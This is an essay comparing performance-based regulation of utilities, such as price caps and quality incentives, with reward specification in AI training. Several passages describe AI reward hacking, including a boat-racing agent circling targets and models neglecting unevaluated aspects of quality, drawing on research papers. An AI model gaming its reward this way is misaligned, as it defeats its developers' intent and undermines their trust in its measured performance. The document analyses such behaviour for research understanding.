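# What Performance-Based Utility Regulation Teaches About Specifying Rewards for AI

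## How utilities are paid by formula, and how that resembles training an AI

Performance-based regulation is a way of controlling companies that have no competitors. A formula ties the income of an electricity, water or telephone company to measured results, such as its costs, the length of its power cuts or customer satisfaction. Regulators adopted this approach widely from the 1980s because the older practice of repaying a utility's reasonable spending gave the utility little reason to spend less. Costs often fell, but some companies let service slip where the formula did not measure it, and some falsified the figures used in the formula.

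AI developers face a related problem. Much of a modern AI model's training consists of scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The rule that produces the score, called the reward function, seldom captures everything the developer wants. Regulators who write payment formulas have been trying to express their goals in numbers for much longer than AI developers have, with real money at stake, and they have left a long written record of what went wrong and what they tried next.

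### Paying a utility for what it spends

Power lines and water mains are so expensive to lay that building a second set would usually raise customers' bills by more than competition could lower them. One company therefore serves each area, and most of its customers cannot switch to another. A public body limits the company's prices to stop it from overcharging them. In most of the United States this is a state commission, and in Britain it is a national regulator such as Ofgem, which covers gas and electricity.

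The traditional American method is cost-of-service regulation, which sets prices to cover a utility's reasonable costs plus an allowed return on its investment. Lowry and Kaufmann's *Performance-Based Regulation of Utilities* describes the procedure. In a hearing called a rate case, the commission estimates what the company prudently needs to spend on labour, capital and other inputs, including a return for investors. The commission divides this total, called the "revenue requirement", among the company's services and sets each price so that expected sales will bring in that service's share. Those prices stand until the company or the commission asks for a new review.

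*The Expansion of Incentive (Performance Based) Regulation of Electricity Distribution and Transmission* (Joskow, 2024) gives two reasons why prices have to cover reasonable costs. Private investors will not pay for equipment that lasts decades unless they expect their money back with a return, and American law entitles a utility to the opportunity to recover its reasonable costs. Any formula that replaces cost-of-service regulation has to meet the same condition.

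If a commission knew the cheapest way to run a network, it could order the company to run it that way and pay no more. It does not know, and the company knows much more. This information advantage has two parts, according to Joskow (2014), in *Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice*. The commission is unsure how expensive the company's territory and equipment really are, and it cannot see how hard the managers are working to hold costs down. His chapter puts the possible payment rules into one line:

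R = a + (1 − b)C

R is the company's revenue, C is its actual cost, a is a fixed sum, and b is the share of any saving that the company keeps. That share is the incentive strength (economists call it "power"). Pure cost-of-service regulation sets both a and b to zero, so revenue equals cost. If managers cut costs from £100 million to £90 million, revenue also falls by £10 million and the owners gain nothing. The commission can see from an audit what the company spent, and the company earns no excess profit, but the managers have no financial reason to look for savings.

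Real cost-of-service regulation gives companies a stronger incentive to cut costs than this, because prices stay fixed between rate cases and the company keeps what it saves in the meantime. Economists call this delay regulatory lag. In his 2024 article, Joskow recalls finding that about a third of the American electric utilities he studied had no formal rate review between 1958 and 1972. Those companies in effect worked under a fixed price for years, though nobody had intended this.

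The other well-known weakness concerns investment. *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint* (Averch and Johnson, 1962) models a monopoly that maximises profit while a regulator limits its rate of return on capital. If the regulator allows 8 percent and investors require only 6, every extra £100 million of equipment yields £2 million a year of pure profit, even if hiring more staff would have done the job more cheaply. The company in the model therefore uses too much capital for its output, and its costs are higher than necessary. It also has a reason to enter other regulated markets, even at a long-run loss, because the assets it acquires there add to the total on which it earns its return. The effect arises only when the allowed return is higher than what investors require, but in the model, costs rise as the allowed return falls towards that level.

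The Averch-Johnson effect shows that cost-of-service regulation is itself a reward rule, under which utilities earn more by investing more capital. People usually credit the economist Alfred Kahn with the saying "All regulation is incentive regulation," though Joskow could not find where Kahn said it.

### The price cap

A price cap limits prices for several years at a time, and the limit moves with inflation less an efficiency target. In Britain the inflation measure was the Retail Price Index, or RPI, so the rule became known as RPI − X:

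permitted price change = inflation − X

With inflation at 5 percent and X at 3 percent, a company that charged £100 for a service last year may charge up to £100 × (1 + 0.05 − 0.03) = £102 this year. The calculation doesn't include the company's own costs, so b is 1 in the earlier equation, and the £10 million saving becomes £10 million of extra profit for each year that the cap lasts. Most caps apply to the average price of a basket of services, and many let the company pass on changes in costs outside its control, such as taxes.

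The cap's drawback is that the regulator must set it high enough for the company to survive if its costs really are high. If they turn out to be low, customers overpay until the next price review, when the regulator periodically resets prices and targets. Joskow describes two poles: cost-of-service regulation, which produces few savings but passes them all to customers, and a permanent fixed price, which produces savings that customers do not receive.

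The British version came out of the sale of the state telephone company, British Telecom (BT). In 1982 the Department of Industry wanted to limit BT's rate of return, with a reassessment every five years. Alan Walters, the prime minister's economic adviser, wanted a levy on profits that depended on output. Ministers asked Stephen Littlechild, a professor at Birmingham, to judge between the two schemes. Littlechild (2024), in *Incentive Regulation from the Inside*, recalls that his draft recommended neither and offered no alternative. With about a week left, he adapted a provision from an abandoned plan for a BT bond, which would have required the company to keep its price increases at least two percentage points below inflation. He applied the cap to the prices of services such as line rentals and local calls, where competition was not imminent, and it became the main proposal of Littlechild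 (1983), in *Regulation of British Telecommunications’ Profitability*. He liked the idea partly because it came from BT's own financial advisers, which made it hard for BT to object.

Littlechild did not mean the cap to last. The minister Kenneth Baker presented the report to the House of Commons on 7 February 1983 and described the cap as a safeguard until competition developed, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1983). Littlechild and his colleague Michael Beesley wrote that year that the rule "holds the fort" until competition arrives and is unsuitable where no competition is in prospect. Three years later, Littlechild recommended it for water, an industry with no prospect of competition.

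The number in the formula, X, had no exact derivation either. Economists say it should roughly equal how much faster the company can raise its productivity than the economy as a whole, with a correction if the prices it pays for labour and materials rise faster or slower than other firms'. In practice, BT's X was negotiated. The Treasury wanted 3 to 5 percent and perhaps as much as 7.5, BT wanted zero or at most 1, and Littlechild reports that the government took about 15 months to arrive at 3.

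### A short history, and what the formulas rest on

Payment by formula is much older than the price cap. In 1855 English gas companies came under a "sliding scale", which lowered the dividend they could pay when they raised prices and, from 1867, also let it rise when prices fell. The sliding scale reached the United States in 1906, when Massachusetts applied it to the Boston Gas Company at the urging of the lawyer Louis Brandeis. *Performance-Based Regulation in a Restructured Electric Industry* (Biewald, Woolf and colleagues, 1997) traces the history from there. The Boston scheme lasted ten years, and one in Washington, D.C., ran from 1925 to 1955. Such schemes tended to falter when inflation was high, because the formulas raised prices automatically and the public suspected that nobody was overseeing them. In the late 1970s and 1980s American regulators tried narrower incentives, some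 for running a single power station. Price caps followed, for telephones in both countries and for gas, airports, water and electricity in Britain. California had fixed some electricity prices for several years at a time since the early 1980s, and in the 1990s it put San Diego Gas & Electric on a comprehensive plan. The 1997 paper found that the plan was thought to have cut costs but passed little of the savings on to customers. Britain replaced RPI − X for its energy networks with RIIO ("Revenue = Incentives + Innovation + Outputs"), which ties money to a wider set of results. For local electricity networks, the first RIIO settlement began in 2015 and the second runs from 2023 to 2028.

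Joskow, an MIT economist who has also sat on the boards of energy companies, thinks formulas complement cost-of-service regulation rather than replace it. A formula such as RPI − X sets how prices may change from a starting point. In practice, that starting point comes from a detailed examination of the company's costs, which the regulator repeats every three to five years or so. His best example is a 2022 order in which the Massachusetts regulator revised the plan for NSTAR, the company that distributes electricity in and around Boston. A little over 100 of the order's 550 pages deal with the performance formula, and the other 450 or so use ordinary cost-of-service methods to set the opening revenue.

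Littlechild's memoir unexpectedly supports this view. RPI − X was meant to avoid calculating profits, yet he concedes that he underestimated how hard it would be to set X without reference to the rate of return. So no one can judge a formula by itself, because a company under a price cap responds to the cap, to the accounts its regulator audits, and to its guess about how the next review will treat it.

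### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and error. The model takes an action in a given situation, such as steering a boat in a video game or writing an answer to a question, and a reward function scores the action with a number. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, or internal settings, to make actions that led to high scores more likely and those that led to low scores less likely. This cycle repeats many times. Mathematically, the reward function assigns a value r to each pair of situation and action, and training searches for the behaviour with the highest expected total of r.

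That procedure makes no reference to what the developer intended. OpenAI once trained a system on a boat-racing game and used the game's points as the reward. The designers wanted a boat that raced well, and the points were a proxy, a measured quantity that stood in for that goal. Targets along the course gave points, and the system learned to circle around them and collect a high score without finishing the race. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on the reward function in a way that defeats its purpose. A utility does something similar when it builds a needless substation because capital earns a return.

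| | Regulated utility | AI model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rule | A regulator, such as Ofgem or a state commission | The developer |
| Who responds | The company's managers | The model, as training changes its parameters |
| What the rule measures | Costs, outages, customer satisfaction | Game points, tests passed, ratings by people or by another model |
| When the rule is revised | At a price review, often every three to five years | Whenever the developer chooses, usually between training runs |

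The comparison is imperfect, most obviously because utility managers already want profit before any regulator writes a formula, while a model's tendencies come partly from the training itself.

### The reward function as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, carefully compare rewards to contracts in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They start from an ideal that economists call the complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent perfectly with the person paying, but hardly anyone can write one. People fail to foresee every circumstance, and covering even the foreseeable ones takes time and money. Some things that matter are also impossible to describe precisely or to prove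 to a court.

They argue that reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons. Designers overlook circumstances, decide that covering another case is not worth the engineering effort, or want something that no known technique can turn into a workable reward. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose and plan to revise the reward once they know more, much as two businesses may sign a short contract and expect to renegotiate. A faulty reward is therefore "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so it makes sense for designers to ask how to do well with an incomplete reward, as economists have asked about incomplete contracts for decades.

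Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that incomplete contracts between people often work because law and custom fill the gaps. They illustrate this with an example from earlier research on AI safety, in which a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. One day a vase stands in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward function does not mention vases. A human worker paid by the box would walk around the vase. Her written contract does not mention vases either, but she knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will also have to draw on norms from outside the reward function. A machine would need to predict which actions a community would condemn and count that condemnation against them.

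The paper argues from analogy and reports no experiment. Part of the argument is also out of date, because a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing can predict quite well what people would say about a broken vase, which the systems of 2018 were much less able to do. But whether that prediction affects what the model does depends on training.

Utility regulation fits their account closely. The price review is a planned renegotiation. In 1983 Littlechild proposed that an outside body, the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, should examine how the BT cap was working after about five years. This is what contract scholars mean by leaving a third party to complete the terms. American commissions can also inspect a company's books and demand more information, and their decisions can be appealed in court. A developer who borrows only RPI − X leaves out this review, inspection and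 appeal.

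## When the formula leaves quality out

A company under a simple price cap gains as much from a pound saved by sending out fewer repair crews as from a pound saved through better equipment. Customers notice the difference, but the formula has no term for it. By the early 1990s, economists had a general theory of how a company behaves when the formula leaves out quality, and American regulators were collecting data that could test it.

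### The multitask problem

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied an agent who divides effort among several tasks when the person paying can measure only some of them. They showed that paying more for a measured task draws effort away from unmeasured tasks that compete with it. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992), George Baker showed that a similar distortion arises whenever the measure tracks the real goal only loosely.

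Suppose a firm puts effort e1 into cutting costs and effort e2 into quality. The regulator pays b for each unit of cost-cutting and nothing for quality. (Here b is a rate of pay per unit of effort, so it can exceed 1.) The managers care a little about quality anyway, perhaps because they dislike bad publicity, and each unit of it is worth 0.6 to them. Their effort costs them

½(e1² + e2²) + ½·e1·e2

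The last term makes the two tasks compete. The more effort the firm already puts into one task, the more an extra unit of the other costs, as happens when the same engineers do both jobs. The firm does best when a little more effort on either task would cost exactly what it brings in:

b = e1 + 0.5·e2
0.6 = e2 + 0.5·e1

Solving the two equations gives e1 = (b − 0.3)/0.75 and e2 = (0.6 − 0.5b)/0.75. Suppose customers value quality three times as much as cost-cutting, so their benefit is e1 + 3·e2.

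| Rate of pay, b | Cost-cutting, e1 | Quality, e2 | Customers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

A regulator who looks only at cost-cutting sees progress in every row, while customers lose a third of their benefit.

How much customers lose depends on c, how strongly the tasks compete (0.5 in the example), and v, the value of a unit of quality to customers (3 in the example). Each increase in b raises e1 and lowers e2 by c times as much, so customers lose only when v × c is greater than 1. If they valued quality at 1.5 instead of 3, they would gain from a higher b even though quality fell. If c were zero, quality would stay at 0.6 whatever the regulator paid for cost-cutting. When the same effort serves both goals, c is negative. For example, a new telephone exchange may be cheaper to run and also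 break down less often, and in that case a stronger reward for saving money improves quality even though nobody pays for it.

So the theory predicts that service gets worse under a price cap only where saving money and serving customers compete for the same resources and nothing else gives the company a reason to maintain service quality.

### Power cuts

American power cuts lasted longer under incentive regulation between 1993 and 1999, according to a 2010 study by Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka (reviewed in Brown and Sappington, *Designing Incentive Regulation in the Electricity Sector*, 2023). The study did not find longer power cuts where the plan also fined the company for poor service. The multitask model predicts this difference, because a fine puts a price on e2 and leaves the company with less to gain from neglecting it.

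The British results in the same review are more favourable. Domah and Pollitt found that service improved between 1985 and 1998, when the government sold the electricity distribution companies and put them under price caps. Because the owners and the formula changed together, the cap may explain only part of the improvement. In 2022, Ajayi and colleagues also found better service in Britain, but under plans that explicitly paid for it.

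In *The Effects of Quality Standards on Electricity Service Reliability*, Malla compared 62 American utilities in 19 states between 1998 and 2011. By 2011, 21 of them had quality standards backed by penalties or rewards. Excluding major storms, customers of utilities with standards went without power for an average of 108 minutes a year, compared with 144 minutes for customers of other utilities. Most of that gap seems to have had other causes. Once Malla controlled for the number of customers, how close together they lived, how much power they bought, and how many of the lines ran underground, the standards accounted for a reduction of just under 4 percent in outage length. Their effect on the number of outages was too small to distinguish from chance.

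Malla also found that utilities with standards spent more per customer on operations and maintenance, which a company under a plain price cap has a reason to cut. But the states did not adopt standards at random, and a state that worries about reliability may also encourage maintenance in other ways.

Studies covering only a few years may also miss slow damage, because a company can postpone trimming trees or replacing old transformers for some time before outages start. *Ontario's Failed Experiment (Part 1)* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2009) reported that reliability in Ontario had declined after ten years of incentive regulation. A decline in one province is weak evidence that incentive regulation was the cause, but ten years is a more realistic period over which to look for a decline.

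### Telephone service, measure by measure

Telephone service provides a fuller test, because American companies reported about a dozen measures of service and most states adopted price caps during the 1990s. The caps had roughly the intended effect on the performance they rewarded. In *The State Telecommunications Industry Under Price-Cap Regulation*, Abel (2000) reviews a study in which Roycroft followed 13 local telephone companies from 1986 to 1998 and attributed a 4 percent productivity gain to state price caps. Abel's own work found that home telephone service prices were 3.7 percent lower in markets with price caps.

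Early studies found no harm to quality. Tardiff and Taylor compared states in 1990, using a consulting firm's index that combined missed installations, reports of trouble, switch failures, complaints and customer satisfaction. Companies whose incentive plans had no quality standard did no worse than companies with no incentive plan. Kridel, Sappington and Weisman surveyed the research to that date in *The effects of incentive regulation in the telecommunications industry* (1996) and also found no sign that quality had suffered. But Tardiff and Taylor looked at a single year, when few states had price caps, and Abel points out that they did not account for other differences between states. A gain on one measure in a combined index can also hide a loss on another.

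Later studies examined each measure of quality separately and found different results. Ai and Sappington (1998) found fewer complaints under price caps but longer repair times. *Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality* (Ai, Martinez and Sappington, 2004) extended the comparison to cover 1991 to 2002. Under incentive regulation, companies installed new lines faster, received fewer reports of trouble and had more satisfied customers, but they also missed more installation appointments and took longer to fix faults.

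The paper's *Technical Appendix* gives regression coefficients for two kinds of incentive regulation, price regulation and earnings sharing. Under earnings sharing, a company gives customers part of any profit above a set level. The table shows the effects these coefficients imply for residential customers, relative to cost-of-service regulation, at the average level of local competition.

| Measure | Price regulation | Earnings sharing |
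|---|---|---|
| Time to install a line (business days) | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| First reports of trouble, per 1,000 lines | −24 | −38 |
| Time to fix a fault (hours) | +2.0 | +5.1 |
| Complaints to regulators, per 100,000 lines | −9 | +4 |
| Installation promises kept (percentage points, approximate) | −0.3 | −0.8 |

Companies had been keeping nearly 99 percent of their promises, so even a fall of 0.3 percentage points means the number of broken promises rose by about a quarter.

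These are ordinary regressions, and states choose how to regulate, so a state might adopt price regulation because its telephone service is already good or because it is bad. To address this, Ai and colleagues repeated the comparison using each state's predicted type of regulation instead of its actual type. They based the prediction mainly on political facts, such as the governor's party and how the state selects its commissioners. Fewer of the differences were statistically significant in this second comparison.

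Some of these results fit the multitask model poorly. Earnings sharing gives the company a weaker incentive to cut costs than price regulation does, because the company keeps less of what it saves, yet repairs slowed more under earnings sharing. The two extra hours under price regulation also depend on whether the company has rivals. For a company with no local competitors, the same coefficients imply repairs about 0.4 hours faster, which is indistinguishable from no change. If the company were simply neglecting customers who could not leave, repairs should be slowest where it had no competition.

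The effect on quality seems to depend more on the kind of quality than on the strength of the incentive. *Local telephone quality-of-service* (Clements, 2004) separates quality that depends on people and procedures from quality that depends on equipment. Higher employment was consistently associated with better quality of the kind that depends on people and procedures, and regulation appeared to affect the two kinds differently. This fits other findings on how the companies saved money. Tardiff and Taylor estimated that a company under incentive regulation could produce the same output with 6 to 7 percent less labour. Ai and Sappington found that price caps were associated with almost 300 extra kilometres of fibre-optic cable a year. Fewer technicians would mean slower repairs and more broken appointments, while newer equipment would mean fewer faults. In the worked example, c would be positive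 for repairs and negative for faults.

That explanation is plausible, but it combines results from separate studies. Abel also warns that companies often promised new equipment in exchange for a price cap, so some of the investment in cable may have come from those promises rather than from the incentive.

Abel also points out that customers do not always lose when service gets worse. Cost-of-service regulation can lead to too much quality, because customers pay for whatever the company reasonably spends on it. They may be better off with a cheaper, slightly slower service, as in the example when v × c is below 1. To tell whether this case applies, a regulator would need to know how much people would pay to have their telephone fixed two hours sooner. Brown and Sappington note that regulators seldom know such values precisely.

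### When a reward omits something the developer wants

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) analyzed how much harm gaps in a reward function can cause. In their model, a person wants more of each of L attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so past some point, more of one attribute means less of another. The AI's reward depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and the AI keeps changing the world until it can't raise the reward any further.

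If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Moving any resource from an omitted attribute to a rewarded one raises the reward, so an AI that optimises completely will move all such resources.

The paper's example is a content recommendation system. Its designer values four attributes equally: advertising revenue, meaningful engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of their values can sum to at most 100, so the total is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. Suppose the reward covers only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero. A platform might start with 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement and 7 for each of the others, a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards the rewarded pair, the total climbs to 20. After that, the reward keeps rising but the total falls, and the process ends with about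 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for the others. The final total is about 14.1, lower than at the start, although stopping halfway would have improved it.

By the main theorem, the harm from fully optimising an incomplete reward has no limit when two conditions hold. First, pushing any attribute far enough, up or down, must lead to a situation that is either impossible or bad. This happens, for example, when each further gain in an attribute is worth less than the last or requires giving up more of the others. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The result holds whichever attributes the designer includes, as long as at least one is left out.

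The theorem makes strong assumptions about how completely the AI optimises and how far the outcome can fall. In the worked example, quality cannot drop below zero, which limits the loss to two points. A legal minimum standard of service limits the loss from a utility in the same way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's AI also gives no weight to the omitted attributes, whereas the managers in the example valued quality at 0.6 and let it reach zero only when b reached 1.2. A company whose managers care about their reputation, or a model that learned decent habits earlier in its training, starts from a better position than the theorem assumes.

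The paper offers two remedies. The first is for the AI to keep every omitted attribute unchanged, so that raising its reward could only do good, but the designer would somehow have to protect a long list of things that nobody had written down. The second is for the designer to revise the reward at regular intervals as circumstances change, much as a price review revises a utility's formula.

### Which axioms carry the conclusion

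Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmström and Milgrom's argument directly to trained models. They conclude that any optimised AI agent will put too little effort into aspects of quality that its evaluation does not cover, whatever the training method. They state five axioms:

1. The quality of an output has N separate aspects, and N is at least two.
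2. The evaluation covers only K of them, fewer than N.
3. The model's division of effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The model has a finite budget of effort, B, to divide.
5. A model with T tools faces at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 aspects of quality, where α is the share of pairs of tools that interact.

The proof also needs an assumption about what the model in effect maximises, which Wang and Huang introduce separately. Let w be the true importance of an aspect and r its weight in the reward. A number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the developer's real goal, drives the model's behaviour. An aspect that the evaluation covers then has a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w in the model's choices, and an aspect it misses has only (1 − λ)w.

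That assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Evaluated aspects get an extra λr and the budget is fixed, so the extra effort they attract must come from aspects that aren't evaluated. The argument depends mainly on this assumption and Axioms 2 and 4. Axiom 1 only guarantees that there is more than one aspect to choose between. Axiom 3 requires some response to the evaluation, which the assumption specifies exactly. Axiom 5 isn't used until the paper turns to tools.

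For example, suppose three aspects are equally important, each with w = 1, and λ is 0.5. The reward gives the first aspect a weight of 5 and the second a weight of 2, and omits the third. The three aspects then have weights of 3, 1.5 and 0.5 in the model's choices. If the quality of each aspect equals twice the square root of the effort put into it, the model puts 78 percent of its effort into the first aspect, 20 percent into the second and 2 percent into the third, whereas the developer would have wanted an equal split.

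The same numbers contradict a claim elsewhere in the paper. Wang and Huang divide each aspect's weight in the model's choices by its true importance and call the result a distortion index. They state that an evaluated aspect with an index above 1 will receive too much effort, and they use this to explain why language models flatter users or pad their answers. The second aspect here has an index of 1.5 but receives 20 percent of the effort when it should receive 33 percent. An aspect can receive too little effort because the reward favours another one even more, so its index has to be compared with those of the other aspects.

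"Too little effort" also means too little compared with the ideal division of the same budget, not less than before. In this model, a bigger budget raises the effort on every aspect, including the ones the evaluation misses, so a more capable AI could improve on all of them and still neglect some. The studies of telephones and power cuts made a different comparison, between service under one type of regulation and service under another. Wang and Huang also assume that effort on one aspect doesn't improve the others. They say, without proving it, that relaxing this assumption would weaken the distortion but not remove it. The fall in telephone faults suggests that such side benefits can be substantial.

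Axiom 5 supports a second result, about AI agents that use tools. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 aspects of quality and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluation that checked one aspect per tool would cover at most 18 percent of them with 10 tools and at most 2 percent with 100. More generally, the share covered shrinks towards zero as tools are added, unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

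Wang and Huang's first result shows only that some distortion exists. It does not support their claim that distortion grows as coverage falls, or their inference that reward hacking must get worse without limit. In their model, distortion can instead shrink as coverage falls. If the developer evaluated nothing, every aspect would have a weight of (1 − λ)w, and the AI would divide its effort in exactly the right proportions. An employer would hardly expect that of a worker whom nobody checks, but their model cannot represent an agent that does less work overall.

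The paper proposes a good experiment that would be more informative than the proof. Researchers would give the same base model progressively larger sets of tools and measure the quality of its work on aspects that its evaluation left out.

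## Putting quality into the formula

Regulators usually respond to neglected quality by measuring it and paying or charging the utility based on the result. The part of the formula that does this for a measured aspect of service is called a quality term. It provides the payment for quality that was missing from the multitask example.

### Standards, unit rates and compensation

A minimum standard sets a level of service and penalises a company that falls below it. A unit rate pays or charges the company for every unit of service, such as each minute of a power cut. Direct compensation goes to the customers who had bad service. Britain uses all three for power cuts. Ofgem's *Strategy decision for the RIIO-ED1 electricity distribution price control* (2013) lists an incentive scheme for interruptions, guaranteed standards of performance and a mechanism for the worst-served customers.

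Under a minimum standard, a company that already passes gains nothing by doing better, and one that expects to fail has no reason to reduce its shortfall unless the penalty grows with it. A unit rate rewards every improvement, but it normally applies to an average, so ten minutes without power for 1,000 customers counts about the same as a week without power for one. Compensation corrects for this because the company owes the most to the customers who received the worst service.

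Economists recommend setting the unit rate at what customers would pay for the improvement. Suppose a company serves a million households, and each would pay 20p to avoid a minute without power. Cutting one minute from the yearly average is worth £200,000 to them. The first minutes are cheap to save, perhaps by trimming trees near the worst lines, but each further minute costs £10,000 more than the one before, so saving m minutes costs £5,000 × m². The company keeps cutting minutes until the next one would cost more than the rate.

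| Rate per minute | Minutes saved | Company's cost | Value to customers | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | 10 | £0.5m | £2m | £1.5m |
| £200,000 | 20 | £2m | £4m | £2m |
| £300,000 | 30 | £4.5m | £6m | £1.5m |
| £400,000 | 40 | £8m | £8m | £0 |

Customers value a saved minute at £200,000. If the rate is set at £100,000 a minute, the company leaves undone some work that customers would gladly pay for, and if it is set at £300,000, the company spends up to that much to save a minute.

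To set this rate, the regulator needs to know how much customers value each minute saved, but not the company's costs, which the company knows better than the regulator does. If every minute is twice as expensive to save in a second company's territory, the same £200,000 rate leads that company to save 10 minutes, which is the right amount there. A minimum standard requiring it to save 20 minutes would cost it £4 million, as much as its customers would gain.

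The rate determines how much service improves, while the target affects how the benefit is split between the company and its customers. If the first company earns the rate from the first minute saved, customers pay £4 million for an improvement worth £4 million to them. If it earns the rate only for minutes saved beyond a target of 10, and pays the same rate for any shortfall, it still saves 20 minutes but customers pay £2 million. The example also assumes the company bears all its own costs. If customers refunded half of its spending, the £200,000 rate would lead it to save 40 minutes, as in the last row of the table.

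### Italy, Britain and the water companies

Italy came close to this design. Cambini, Croce and Fumagalli (2014), in *Output-based incentive regulation in electricity distribution*, explain that from 2000 the Italian regulator set yearly targets for minutes without power per customer in more than 300 districts and paid or charged companies for the difference. Based on a customer survey, it set the rates per minute for each kilowatt of average demand at 18 euro cents for households and 36 cents for businesses. A home that uses 2,700 kilowatt-hours a year draws 0.31 kilowatts on average, so a minute without power counted as about 5.5 cents.

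The national average fell by more than 60 minutes per customer between 2000 and 2003, by less than 20 in the next four years and by about 10 in the four after that. The scheme may not have caused all of the decline, since there was no comparison group and a country that starts with long power cuts has easy improvements available. But it doesn't seem to have forced a trade-off between quality and cost. Cambini and her colleagues examined the local units of Enel, which distributed 86 percent of the country's electricity, and found that the units that did well on costs also did well on quality payments. This was partly luck, since the layout of the network and the mix of customers helped with both.

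The rewards continued after most of the improvement had stopped. Across the Enel units, minutes lost fell from 74 in 2004 to 51 in 2006, but only to 49 in 2007. Yet the average net reward per unit rose from €0.55 million in 2004 to €1.58 million in 2007. At the survey's prices, the 2007 reward corresponds to beating the target by roughly 25 to 30 minutes, so the targets were far too easy by then. The estimate is rough because the actual rule caps payments and averages two years. When the regulator reset the targets in 2008, the average reward fell to €0.47 million. Since 2004, customers had also repaid Enel's capital costs in full, so the company could recover the price of new equipment and then collect a reward for the shorter power cuts that resulted.

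Britain's scheme bases payments on both the number of interruptions and the minutes lost. In 2001–02, just before the payments began, the average customer lost 89 minutes, according to a minister's written answer in Hansard (2002). The companies' trade body, the Energy Networks Association, gives 33 minutes for 2019–20, down from 39 in 2015. It describes this as the average length of a power cut, which may not be quite the same measure, but the fall is large either way. As in Italy, nobody knows how much of it would have happened without the scheme.

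More recently the companies have been missing their targets. Ofgem's *Annual report* (2026) covers the first two years of the current settlement, when the six groups that own Britain's local networks paid net penalties of £50.9 million for interruptions. It also covers three environmental measures with no financial reward or penalty, such as oil leaks from old underground cables, and 12 of the 14 local networks missed a target on at least one of them. These misses don't clearly show that companies neglect whatever earns them nothing, because 10 of the 14 also missed their target for minutes lost, which does affect their revenue, and the companies set the environmental targets themselves.

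Water companies in England and Wales have worked under similar rules, called outcome delivery incentives, since 2015. The regulator Ofwat sets targets for leakage, interruptions to supply, sewage flooding and other results. Most targets carry a payment or charge for each unit by which a company beats or misses them. For 2023–24 the companies together owed their customers about £158 million, which Ofwat returned through lower bills. The targets were clearly not too easy, but such a large penalty also means the threat of losing money was not enough to produce the service Ofwat wanted.

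### How quality terms go wrong

In *How Performance-Based Regulation for Utilities Can Go Wrong*, an opinion piece in The Regulatory Review (5 May 2026), the regulatory economist Kenneth Costello warns that a company can deliver too much of a rewarded quality, for example by overspending on safety. He proposes that regulators check whether customers gain at least as much from better performance as they pay in rewards, and end or change any scheme that fails. He names no scheme that failed, but the Italian rewards of 2007 show why the check is worth making.

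Definitions create another weakness. Only interruptions longer than three minutes count towards the payments in Italy, and Ofgem (2001) used the same threshold for Britain. A company that restores power after two minutes instead of four avoids the charge for all four minutes, although its customers have gained only two. It gains nothing by shortening a two-minute cut to one. The threshold therefore overstates the value of automatic switches that restore power quickly, useful as they are. The Italian scheme also leaves out faults on the national transmission network and events beyond the company's control, while Ofgem's *RIIO-ED1 regulatory instructions and guidance* (2020) has a reporting category called "Occurrences Not Incentivised". Such exclusions are fair to a company hit by a freak storm, but they also weaken its reason to prepare for storms and make it profitable to argue about which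 category a power cut belongs in.

Sometimes a regulator finds these problems before any money depends on the measure. Britain's local networks increasingly have to manage flows of power as well as maintain cables, for instance by paying customers to use less at busy times, and Ofgem planned to reward them for doing this well. A panel of experts and a survey of the people affected would each determine 40 percent of the payment, and three statistics would determine the remaining 20 percent. In Ofgem's *RIIO-ED2 Distribution System Operation Incentive metrics decision* (2024), the regulator decided after six months of work with the companies not to use the statistics:

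- One measured how far a company had avoided building new capacity by paying customers to be flexible. Four of the 14 networks had no historical data, and three reported results far above 100 percent.
- Another measured how accurately a company forecast the load on its local transformers. Every network already scored above 95 percent, so a target set at the average would have put 11 of them ahead before they had done anything.
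- A third measured how efficiently a company limited cuts to customers who had accepted a connection that it could restrict when the network was full. Only seven networks had past data. More of these connections mean more restrictions, so a badly set target could have rewarded a company for connecting fewer people.

All ten organisations that responded to Ofgem's consultation agreed that the statistics weren't ready. Ofgem still requires companies to work towards reporting them, and hopes to attach money to them later. It split the 20 percent equally between the panel and the survey. Northern Powergrid, one of the companies, objected that a panel would reward the best submission instead of the best operator. The incentive has paid out £58.1 million in two years, more than any other in the settlement and more than enough to offset the industry's penalties for power cuts.

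Adding measures can also weaken the existing ones. Ofgem's 2026 report assesses each network on 13 measures. If each measure has its own rate, based on what customers would pay, adding a fourteenth doesn't weaken the other 13. But if the regulator sets the total money at stake and then divides it among the measures, each new one makes the others matter less, and a company may reasonably ignore a measure that has little money attached and is expensive to improve.

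Quality is hardest to pay for when nobody can observe it until years later. Suppose water pipes last 100 years, so a company should replace 5 percent of them in a five-year period, but it replaces only 1 percent. If overdue pipes burst twice as often as others, bursts rise by about 4 percent, an increase that one mild winter could hide. The company has saved four-fifths of its replacement budget while its quality measures still look fine.

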